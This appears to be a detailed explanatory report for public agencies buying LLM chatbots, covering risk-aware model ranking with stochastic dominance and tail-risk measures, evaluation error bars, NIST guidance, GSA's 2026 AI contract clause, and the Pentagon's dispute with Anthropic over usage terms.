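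Stochastic dominance compares the whole lists. Let F<sub>X</sub>(t) be the probability that X scores t or less, and let Q<sub>X</sub>(p) be the score below which a share p of X's answers fall, its "quantile". X dominates Y in the first order if

F<sub>X</sub>(t) ≤ F<sub>Y</sub>(t) for every t, or equivalently Q<sub>X</sub>(p) ≥ Q<sub>Y</sub>(p) for every p.

In the table, this would mean that X's score was at least as high as Y's in every column. Everyone who prefers higher scores would then prefer X, however they feel about risk. Neither chatbot meets this condition, because X's worst answer scores higher than Y's, but Y's second-worst answer scores higher than X's.

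Second-order dominance compares running sums instead. X dominates Y in the second order if

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>p</sup> Q<sub>X</sub>(u) du ≥ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>p</sup> Q<sub>Y</sub>(u) du for every p.

X meets this condition because its running sum is never below Y's, so every risk-averse decision maker prefers X or is indifferent. "Risk-averse" here means that an extra point matters more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. For example, raising a 2 to a 3 is worth more than raising a 9 to a 10. The result holds even if benefits officials disagree about how much more it is worth.

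Tail value at risk (TVaR), which finance also calls conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average score among the worst share p of answers:

TVaR<sub>X</sub>(p) = (1/p) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>p</sup> Q<sub>X</sub>(u) du.

The last two rows of the table give its values at 20%, 40% and so on. Second-order dominance means that X's TVaR is at least as high as Y's at every p.

Standard deviation is a poor substitute for either measure because it also penalizes unusually good answers. If an organization ranks chatbots by mean score minus standard deviation, a chatbot that always scores 5 gets a 5. A chatbot that scores 5 on 90% of its answers and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so it gets only a 4, even though it never scores below 5.

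Tests for first- or second-order stochastic dominance don't help an office that grades answers only as harmful or harmless. With two possible scores, the model with the lower error rate dominates under either test.

### How the IBM method ranks models

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) turned these ideas into a procedure for ranking foundation models. The team, from IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, first posted the work in 2023.

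The procedure starts by combining several measures, such as accuracy and toxicity, into one score per answer. It replaces each measurement with its percentile among all answers from all the models, which puts the measures on a common scale. The "metrics portfolio" is a weighted geometric mean of these percentiles:

R = F<sub>1</sub>(m<sub>1</sub>)<sup>λ<sub>1</sub></sup> × F<sub>2</sub>(m<sub>2</sub>)<sup>λ<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × F<sub>N</sub>(m<sub>N</sub>)<sup>λ<sub>N</sub></sup>, where the weights λ add up to 1.

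An answer at the 90th percentile for helpfulness and the 10th for safety has an equally weighted geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, compared with an ordinary average of 0.50. The geometric mean therefore lowers the score more than an ordinary average does when an answer does badly on one measure.

Exact dominance is rare in real data, so the procedure measures how far a model falls short of it. Write I<sub>X</sub>(p) for the running sum ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>p</sup> Q<sub>X</sub>(u) du. The second-order violation ratio of X over Y is

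ε(X, Y) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [max(0, I<sub>Y</sub>(p) − I<sub>X</sub>(p))]² dp / ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [I<sub>X</sub>(p) − I<sub>Y</sub>(p)]² dp.

The ratio is 0 if X dominates Y and 1 if Y dominates X. For the two chatbots above, it is 0. If Y's worst answer had scored 3 instead of 2, Y would have the higher mean, so neither chatbot would dominate. The ratio would then be 0.15, which still favors X, but some risk-averse buyers might prefer Y.

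An absolute test checks whether the violation ratio is below a chosen threshold. Nitsure and colleagues tried 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. Because no single threshold suits every set of models, they also propose a relative test, which averages each model's violation ratios against all the other models and ranks the model with the lowest average first.

The procedure uses a bootstrap to estimate how much of a difference between models could be luck. It draws a new sample of the same size from each model's scores, with repeats allowed, recalculates the ratios, and does this 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. The printed algorithm then appears to divide that spread by √n, although the spread already reflects the sample size. With 5,000 answers, this would make the margin of error about 70 times too small. The team's code may not do this, but anyone who rebuilds the method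 from the paper should check this step.

Comparing twelve models in pairs takes 132 tests, counting each direction separately. If each test used a 5% significance level, six or seven could produce a false winner even if the models were identical. The procedure therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among all the tests. A Borda count then ranks the models by the number of tests each one wins.

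Adding a losing model can change the winner of the relative test, just as a losing offer can change the winner under weighted scoring. Suppose model S scores 40 on half its answers and 60 on the rest, while model T scores 30 on half and 85 on the rest. S's violation ratio over T is 0.49, so S narrowly ranks first. If the buyer adds model U, a near-copy of T that scores 30 on half and 84 on the rest, S's average ratio becomes 0.47 and T's falls to 0.25, because T completely dominates U. T now ranks first, although S and T have not changed. A vendor could exploit this by entering a slightly worse version of its own product. A buyer with two finalists should compare them directly.

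### Twelve models following instructions

In the first experiment, Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 models on 5,000 instructions from the existing Mix-Instruct dataset. They scored each answer against a reference answer using eight automatic measures, such as BLEU. The risk was therefore that a model would drift from the instruction, which isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers used ChatGPT's judgments of which answers were better as a stand-in for human opinion.

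The table gives the ranks from 2023–24. All 12 models are long out of date, so the results are useful only for comparing the methods.

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, using ChatGPT's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
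| Koala | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dolly v2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| MOSS 6B | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| MPT-7B Instruct | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Mean win rate, which many leaderboards used, measures how often a model beats its rivals but not by how much. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance, because its bad answers were very bad. A buyer who relied on win rates would have considered it average.

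Mean win rate orders 16 of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 models differently from the ChatGPT ranking in the last column. Second-order dominance on the portfolio and first-order dominance each differ from it on nine pairs. The improvement over win rates therefore seems to come from using the whole distribution of scores, and this experiment gives little reason to prefer second-order dominance, the risk-averse version. ChatGPT is also a weak standard because its judgments can be wrong.

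### Five models and toxic text

The second experiment measured toxicity. Five models completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts from a public collection, ten times each, which gave roughly 200,000 completions per model. Google's Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the completions both alone and together with their prompts on six measures, including insults, threats and profanity.

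These are the second-order ranks on the portfolio, with 1 the least toxic.

| Model | Toxic prompts, completion alone | Non-toxic prompts, completion alone | Both sets, completion alone | Toxic prompts, text with prompt | Non-toxic prompts, text with prompt | Both sets, text with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
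| MPT 30B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Falcon 40B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The ranking depends heavily on the prompts. When the rater saw only the completions, MPT ranked as the least toxic model on toxic prompts but fourth on ordinary ones. The second result would matter more to a benefits office, which mostly gets ordinary questions. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that toxicity rose with size among the Llama models. That holds when toxic and ordinary prompts are combined, but the largest Llama ranked least toxic on toxic prompts when the rater also saw the prompt.

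With the prompt included, Falcon ranked last on each set separately but second on the two combined. Exact dominance on fixed scores can't reverse like this, because a model that dominates another on both sets also dominates it on any equal mixture of them. The reversal may come from the relative test, from percentiles that changed when the researchers pooled the sets, or from a mistake in the table. A buyer should check the separate results before trusting a combined rank.

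### Faults that occur together

The portfolio formula does not account for how the measures are related within a model's answers. Suppose two chatbots each get 10% of answers wrong and each leave out the advice to check with a caseworker in 10% of answers. In the first chatbot, the wrong answers are the ones that leave out the advice. In the second, every wrong answer includes it. The chatbots have the same score on each measure, but the first is more dangerous because nobody who gets a wrong answer is told to check it.

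Nitsure and colleagues also tried a version of the portfolio that accounts for such relationships. It agreed better with ChatGPT's ranking, but it needed far more data and took 1.5 hours to compute on 5,000 samples instead of 0.87 seconds.

*Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compares models without combining the measures. Model X dominates Y if their results can be paired so that X is at least as good as Y on every measure in every pair. The team measures departures from this ideal with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A smoothing step makes the calculation practical with limited data.

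On the same 12 models, now with nine measures, this method came closer to the ChatGPT ranking than either version of the portfolio did. But it covers only first-order dominance. Rioux and colleagues leave the risk-averse version to future work, so the method can't yet provide a risk-averse ranking for a buyer who mainly fears the worst answers.

### Error bars and related questions

Most published scores need simpler corrections first. Miller recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For yes/no grades, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the measured rate. This formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because p = 0 gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The office should use the 3/n bound in that case.

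Questions that belong together also need special treatment. Suppose the office writes 300 questions and rewords each one ten times. If a chatbot gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, 3,000 clean answers are worth only 300, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Miller uses "clustered" standard errors, which add the correlation between related questions:

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> (s<sub>i,c</sub> − s̄)(s<sub>j,c</sub> − s̄)].

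Here s<sub>i,c</sub> is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. Accounting for the groups raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

An invented example in the same paper shows how these corrections can change a purchasing decision. One model scores higher on a math test and a second scores higher on the other two tests, so the second looks better overall. After Miller compares the models question by question and groups related questions, only the first model's lead in math is statistically significant.

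Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces noise, but it can't make up for having too few questions. Miller advises against lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, just to make the scores more stable, because this changes the behavior being tested. The office should test at the temperature it plans to use.

Common practice lags behind this advice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error should be twice as large, a buyer needs four times as many answers to get the precision it expected. Buyers don't have to program the corrections themselves. For example, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that implements decades-old methods for clustered, paired and multiple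 comparisons.

### What NIST and its partners advise

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, includes procurers among its intended readers. It separates two things that a score can mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all similar questions. Buyers nearly always want to know generalized accuracy, which is less certain because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. The report covers tests of 22 leading models on three public benchmarks, and its figures suggest that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

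The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They can narrow the error bars without further testing but rely on more assumptions about the questions. They can also reveal faulty questions, which would help an office whose caseworkers disagree about the right answer.

Two NIST drafts cover the wider evaluation process. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a January draft on choosing, running and reporting tests, and NIST asked procurement specialists for comments. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's own goals.

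Ten governments, including the US and Britain, contributed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper advises evaluators to work out in advance whether a test has enough questions and to check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. It does not explain how to interpret the results, which a benefits office would most need help with. None of the advice described here gives a maximum error rate that a buyer should accept.

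### Assumptions that can change the answer

All the formulas above assume that the test questions resemble real ones. A larger sample doesn't correct for a mismatch. If the office collected its 3,000 questions in March and the food-benefit rules changed in October, the 3/n bound applies only to questions like those from March. The toxicity experiment shows how much a different mix of prompts can change a ranking.

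The grades also have to be right. If an automatic grader flags a share t of real errors and a share f of good answers, and the true error rate is θ, it will flag a share

r = tθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (r − f)/(t − f).

Suppose a model's true error rate θ is 8 in 10,000, and the grader flags 90% of wrong answers (t) and 0.5% of correct ones (f). The grader then flags about 57 answers in 10,000. If the office thinks f is 0.4%, the formula gives an error rate of 19 in 10,000, and the office wrongly rejects a model that meets the cap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few human grades with many automatic ones to correct for such mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model's error rate exceeds a set limit when the grader is imperfect. When errors are this rare, having staff read all 57 flagged answers is simpler.

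Percentiles cause another problem in the IBM portfolio, because they show how an answer ranks but not how bad it is. If the worst answer in the pool is only slightly rude, it gets the same percentile as a disastrous answer would. A portfolio's tail therefore contains the lowest-ranked answers, which may all be harmless or all be intolerable. An office that has scored severity directly should compare those scores without converting them to percentiles.

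The weights can also hide harm. With a weight of 10% on safety, an answer at the 1st percentile for safety and the 95th for everything else gets 0.01<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.95<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.60. An answer at the 55th percentile on everything gets 0.55, so the dangerous answer scores higher. Second-order dominance compares these scores, so it can't correct for the choice of weights.

Failures may also come in groups. The earlier chatbot makes all its harmful errors in one month out of a hundred, while its rival averages as many errors but makes unrelated mistakes. A random sample of answers from all months would give both the same error rate, and the two would also be equal under dominance on single answers. If the office compares months instead, the average over the worst 1% of months is 3,000 errors for the first chatbot and fewer than 50 for the rival. No office will wait for a hundred months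 of data, so it has to create the rare event in a designed test.

Some harms are too rare to appear in a test sample of practical size. One approach estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, then uses the riskiest questions to forecast the worst case among many more. If F(τ) is the share of questions whose probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent questions has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tried such forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as in the test, but didn't study what happens when real questions differ from test questions.

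*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from using 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the rest. The queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, so a random split would probably put versions of the same request on both sides, making prediction easier than it would be with new requests. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of how quickly the worst cases get worse are unreliable. It also notes that TVaR measures the size of tail losses but not the shape of the tail. For a harm that has never appeared in testing, a safeguard such as passing eligibility questions to a person protects better than a forecast.

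### When dominance is enough

A risk-averse office should choose chatbot X over Y if X costs no more and has second-order dominance over Y on scores the office trusts. Its officials can disagree about how much worse a disastrous answer is than a mediocre one and still make the same choice. If X has first-order dominance, they should choose it even if they aren't risk-averse.

Dominance can't show that X is safe enough to use. If every answer from both chatbots had scored five points lower, X would still dominate Y, but the office should probably buy neither. Dominance also can't settle the choice when the safer model costs more or when the running sums cross. The violation ratio gives a winner when the sums cross, but it relies on a tradeoff between average and tail performance that the office might not accept.

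A stated limit fills the first gap, but the office has to choose one that measures what it cares about. Suppose it treats any score below 9 as a failure and allows 20% failures. Y passes with one failure in five and X fails with three, even though X dominates Y in the second order, because the cap doesn't measure how bad each failure is. If the office instead sets a TVaR limit that requires the worst 20% of answers to average at least 5, X passes with 6 and Y fails with 2. A model that dominates another in the second order passes every TVaR limit that the other passes.

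*SHARP* (2026) builds a limit of this kind into model selection. It measures harm as a loss, so higher is worse, and admits a model only if

CVaR<sub>0.95</sub>(L) ≤ τ,

where L is the model's loss on a prompt and τ is the largest acceptable average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Several of the models it tested had similar average losses but very different tails, so a limit on the average would have treated them alike.

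A measured tail is still only an estimate, so the limit needs a confidence level as well. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses answers rated by people to choose a setting λ such that

P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R is the tail risk, α the limit and 1 − δ the confidence. In a benefits chatbot, λ might control how readily the system hands a question to a caseworker. The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the rated ones, and the office still has to choose α and δ itself.

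## Contract terms on use, model changes and suspension

Suppose the benefits office tests model B in March, finds that it meets the cap and signs a contract. In June the developer replaces the model with a newer version. In August the vendor discovers that a subcontractor has been keeping applicants' questions on its own servers. Even a sound test in March couldn't have predicted either event, so the office needs a contract that specifies who reports such events, how quickly, what the office may do about them and who pays.

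The most detailed public example is clause 552.239-7001, which GSA wrote for LLMs bought through its government-wide contracts. GSA circulated a draft in March 2026 and a revision in June. It announced the final version on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

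A state office that buys through GSA might come under such a clause without drafting one itself. The March draft defined "Government" as any body allowed to buy through GSA, and federal law lets states buy information technology from GSA's schedules, which are catalogs of vendors with pre-negotiated terms. An office that buys elsewhere can copy any parts it wants from any version of the clause.

### From the March draft to the text in force

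The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for AI capabilities. It would have banned foreign AI systems, including any AI component that a non-American entity made or controlled. A literal reading would have excluded an American chatbot with an AI search tool written in France. Vendors on the GSA schedules would have had 60 days to accept the terms or lose their place, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The law firm also warned of triple damages under the False Claims Act, because OMB had made compliance material to payment.

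Companies objected, and GSA rewrote much of the clause twice.

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM products the government buys, if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Vendors must favor American-run LLMs as far as possible | Rules on origin remain, with relief for fully open models and open-source components |
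| Who is bound besides the contractor | The contractor answers for whoever supplies the AI | Four kinds of supplier, each with its own clause | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until performance problems are fixed | The same | At any time |
| Cost of removing a failed system | The contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

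The final scope is narrower than the June draft's in that it leaves out AI that a contractor uses only internally, such as a chatbot that drafts staff emails. It is also wider, because the June draft exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors, while the final text expressly covers document and productivity tools in which the LLM is a material feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If a software company adds an "assistant" button to an agency's case-management system, the company and the agency could disagree about whether the button is a material feature.

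GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices" in the commercial AI market. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group whose members account for much of the business done through GSA's contracts, made a more modest case. It argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) and related remarks that contractors can answer only for what they control. A reseller, for instance, can't stop a developer's employees from reading users' conversations. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed several of the June changes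 but asked GSA to phase the clause in.

GSA accepted much of this. It dropped the four supplier clauses and tied the duties to handling government data. But it also tightened some terms. Contractors must now use "best efforts" in vetting their AI subcontractors, where the June draft required only due diligence.

### Seven days to report a weaker model

Under the final clause, a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about any material change that makes the model's output materially more biased, weakens its safeguards or the limits on its behavior, or makes its answers less truthful or its performance worse.

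If the benefits chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, it gives about 23,000 in seven days, so an update that raised its harmful errors from 8 to 30 per 10,000 answers would cause about 50 extra harmful errors in that time. In both drafts, the seven days began only when the contractor identified the problem, and a contractor may never identify it. The developer probably doesn't test its updates on one state's rules about medical deductions, and a small software maker may not test the updates at all.

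The word "material" also leaves room for argument. A vendor could reasonably think a slightly chattier version isn't a material change, even if the extra sentences contain errors about deadlines. The office can avoid this dispute by listing the changes that always require notice, such as a new model version, new built-in instructions or a different filter.

The drafts also provided for notice before a change, which would help the office more. The June draft required a contractor to give 30 days' written notice before adding, replacing or materially changing an LLM, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Before retiring a model, the contractor also had to give the agency access to the old and new models at the same time. The March draft had set this overlap at 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor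 one, but contractors only had to make a "reasonable effort" to provide it.

The length of the overlap between the old and new versions limits what the office can find out. The office needs about 6,100 graded answers from each version to distinguish a rate of 8 harmful errors per 10,000 answers from a rate of 30. If it has already graded the old version, one caseworker spending a minute on each new answer needs about two and a half working weeks, which fits into a 30-day overlap but not a 15-day one. The version number is also a poor guide to how much an update will affect food benefits, since even a minor update could change how the chatbot interprets the manual.

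Vendors can fairly object to such terms. Letson and colleagues point out that updates that subtly shift a model's performance are common in a fast-moving market, so contractors will need monitoring that can catch and report them within a week. A reseller may learn about an update only when the developer announces it. In practice, the office can require the reseller by contract to pass on the developer's notice within a day or two, and keep doing its own tests.

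### Violations, security incidents and wrong answers

The final clause requires contractors to notify the contracting officer of a material violation within 72 hours. The vendor would have to do so if it learned that a subcontractor was training a model on applicants' questions.

The March draft used the same deadline for security incidents, including suspected ones. It also required the contractor to send daily updates until it had resolved the incident and to keep the relevant logs for 90 days. An office could want both kinds of report, because a security incident, such as an outsider stealing conversations, can happen even if the vendor has kept every promise, and a vendor can break its promises about data without any outsider being involved.

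Neither kind of incident necessarily includes a chatbot giving 3,000 people the wrong income limit. The vendor's security may be intact, and the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, so even a serious error might not be a violation. To hear about such errors, the benefits office would have to define a third kind of incident. It could require the vendor to report, within a day of learning of it, any harmful error likely to have reached more than, say, ten people. The report should state which questions triggered the error and when it began, so caseworkers can try to contact those affected.

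### Testing and suspending the model after the award

The government may run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. Under the March draft, an agency could test the system at any time, as configured for its own users, and the contractor had to supply tools for running the tests automatically. The agency didn't have to reveal its questions or methods.

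These terms would also help keep an agency's secret questions out of a model's training. The March draft classed the questions as government data, which contractors may not use to train models. A vendor could still break the rule secretly, but it would risk losing the contract.

Regular tests are also the only defense against changes that nobody reports. In June, GSA asked for comments on whether the clause dealt with changes to an LLM that could "covertly" affect an agency's data or decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The benefits office could rerun a few hundred of its questions every week and compare the answers with the previous week's. That sample would be too small to measure an error rate of 8 in 10,000, but it would probably reveal that someone had replaced the model.

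Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports checking models for bias but objects to testing for "unsolicited ideological content" because the phrase could mean almost anything. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), McSherry worries that officials could use it to reject vendors whose models express views the officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left some room for political pressure on vendors, but much less than the earlier versions. A vague standard also harms agencies with no political aims, because vendors can't fix a fault that hasn't been defined.

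Under the final clause, an agency can stop using the model at any time without first showing a performance problem. This favors the buyer, but only helps if the buyer has another way to do the work. If the benefits office suspends its chatbot, callers go back to waiting an hour for a caseworker. As a backup, the office could keep a simpler version that answers questions only about documents and payment dates, or a second model that has already passed the office's test.

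Suspension is also easier to justify than ending a contract for the vendor's fault, which normally requires the vendor to have broken a promise. It is hard to prove that a vendor broke a promise to make "reasonable efforts". If the contract states the cap of 10 harmful errors per 10,000 answers, along with the test size and the burden of proof, both sides can tell whether the vendor has met the cap.

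### Data and open models

All three versions bar contractors from using the government's data to train or improve models for anyone else. The March draft gave the government ownership of all its users' inputs and the model's outputs, and required the contractor to delete them when the contract ended.

The final clause also protects "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works. The definition resembles one that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, proposed at a public session in July. If a vendor counted each agency's questions by subject, a sudden rise in questions about one foreign port might expose a planned operation, even if the vendor never read the questions. Such counts are less sensitive for a benefits office, though a landlord might pay to know which neighborhoods ask about eviction.

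Models that anyone can download posed the hardest problem. The June draft would have imposed duties on a model's developer, but the publisher of a downloadable model may have no contract with the government and never see the government's data. Nvidia warned that such publishers couldn't comply, which would shut their models out of government work. Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its platform, objected to being held responsible for models it couldn't control. If both objections were accepted, nobody would be responsible for a downloadable model's faults.

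GSA responded by tying the duties to the handling of government data, so they now apply to a company that hosts a model for an agency but not to a publisher that never handles the data. The clause also distinguishes "fully open" models, whose weights, architecture, code and training data are all published, from "open-weight" models, whose weights are published without the code and data used to train them. Will reports that contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down the supply chain for fully open models or other open-source components, but the exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

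The distinction makes some sense, since outsiders can search published training data for signs of tampering. But very few models qualify. The developers of most well-known downloadable models, including Qwen, publish only the weights. Apertus, a Swiss model in Amsterdam's comparison, was released with its training data and code, so it would probably count as fully open, but it scored well below the others on factuality. The easiest open model to clear under these rules may therefore be a poor choice for an office that wants correct answers about food benefits.

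### Who pays when a model has to go

Removing a chatbot costs money even if nobody was harmed, because staff have to export the conversations, rewrite the website, and connect and test a replacement. The March draft required the contractor to pay reasonable "decommissioning" costs if an agency ended the contract because the model violated the unbiased AI principles. The June draft added a written warning, a chance to fix the fault, and a cap on those costs, with the amount left blank. The final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected order.

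A cap tied to the price has little to do with the cost of leaving. At $5 per 1,000 answers, a million of model B's answers cost $5,000, so the vendor would owe at most 25% of that, or $1,250. On a $600,000 order, roughly the reported cost of the foundations of New York City's chatbot, the cap would be $150,000. The cap applies only to the cost of removing the system. If a family loses its food benefits because of a wrong answer, the office needs another contract term, or insurance, to recover what it has to pay the family.

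The office has to show whose fault the error was before it can recover anything. The March draft would have made this easier by requiring an AI system to summarize its steps and to link to and quote its sources. If the chatbot quoted last year's manual, the office could check whether the vendor had failed to load the new one or its own staff had failed to send it. The contractors' coalition objected that its members couldn't force developers to disclose that much about a model's intermediate steps. The coalition may be right about the model's reasoning, but the maker of a chatbot that works from a manual can record which page the chatbot retrieved.

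### How standard commercial terms compare

Most buyers sign terms that the vendor wrote, though large customers can negotiate different ones. The table compares GSA's clause with the business terms and documentation that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025.

| Risk | GSA's clause | OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the buyer's data | Prohibited | Not done by default |
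| A change makes the model worse | Notice within seven days | No equivalent deadline |
| The developer retires a model | 30 days' notice and an overlap in the June draft | Advance notice; Anthropic commits to at least 60 days for public models |
| Suspension | The government can stop using the model at any time | The vendor can suspend a customer that breaks its rules |
| Liability | A cap of 25% of the order on removal costs | A cap on most claims of about 12 months' fees |
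| Wrong answers | Reasonable efforts to answer factually | No promise that answers are accurate |

Palantir's complaint about commercial practice is therefore only partly right. The ban on training matches what the leading developers already offered their business customers, and Anthropic's notice before retiring a model was twice as long as the notice in GSA's June draft. The main differences concern reports of weaker performance and which party may suspend the other.

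A fee-based cap can leave the vendor liable for very little when the service is cheap. If the benefits office pays $5,000 a year, that is roughly the most it could recover, even if 800 harmful errors cost families $400,000. Both developers also promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise doesn't cover a family's claim over lost food benefits.

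Vendors can reasonably reply that low prices depend on limited liability. A developer that earns half a cent per answer can't insure every answer against a $500 loss. The office could pay more for a vendor that accepts a higher liability cap, or spend the money on having caseworkers check eligibility answers. The checks would help the families more, because they would prevent some errors that a higher cap would only compensate for.

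Buyers can also limit unwanted changes without a special clause. Both developers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the developer retires it. An office that runs downloaded weights can keep them indefinitely. But a fixed model doesn't receive improvements or security fixes, and its information about the rules becomes outdated.

### Who decides which uses are allowed

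Vendors' usage policies also restrict what customers may do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as essential government services without human review. A benefits office that let a model reject applications by itself would break that rule, even if state law allowed it. The restriction would protect applicants, who had no part in the purchase.

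GSA tried to stop vendors from setting such limits in its March draft. The draft gave the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". But it didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter that blocked questions about drugs, but a model trained to refuse them could have kept doing so.

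The benefits office might like part of this term, because a crude filter can block harmless questions. But the term could also remove a filter that keeps the chatbot from telling a particular family whether they qualify. An office that wants only some refusals has to list the ones it wants.

The June draft limited the license to the purposes in each contract but kept the ban on refusals, according to Letson and colleagues. The final clause overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it. The vendor and agency may disagree about what counts as a conflict, so it helps for the agency to name any use it cares about in the order.

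Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the March draft appeared soon after all federal agencies had been ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over almost the same wording as the draft's license.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

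In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal as soon as practical and within 180 days.

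Hegseth issued one designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement statute, and another under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The 2018 act has a broader definition of risk, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged both designations, so two courts considered nearly the same facts.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, setting aside the designation under the military statute and finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

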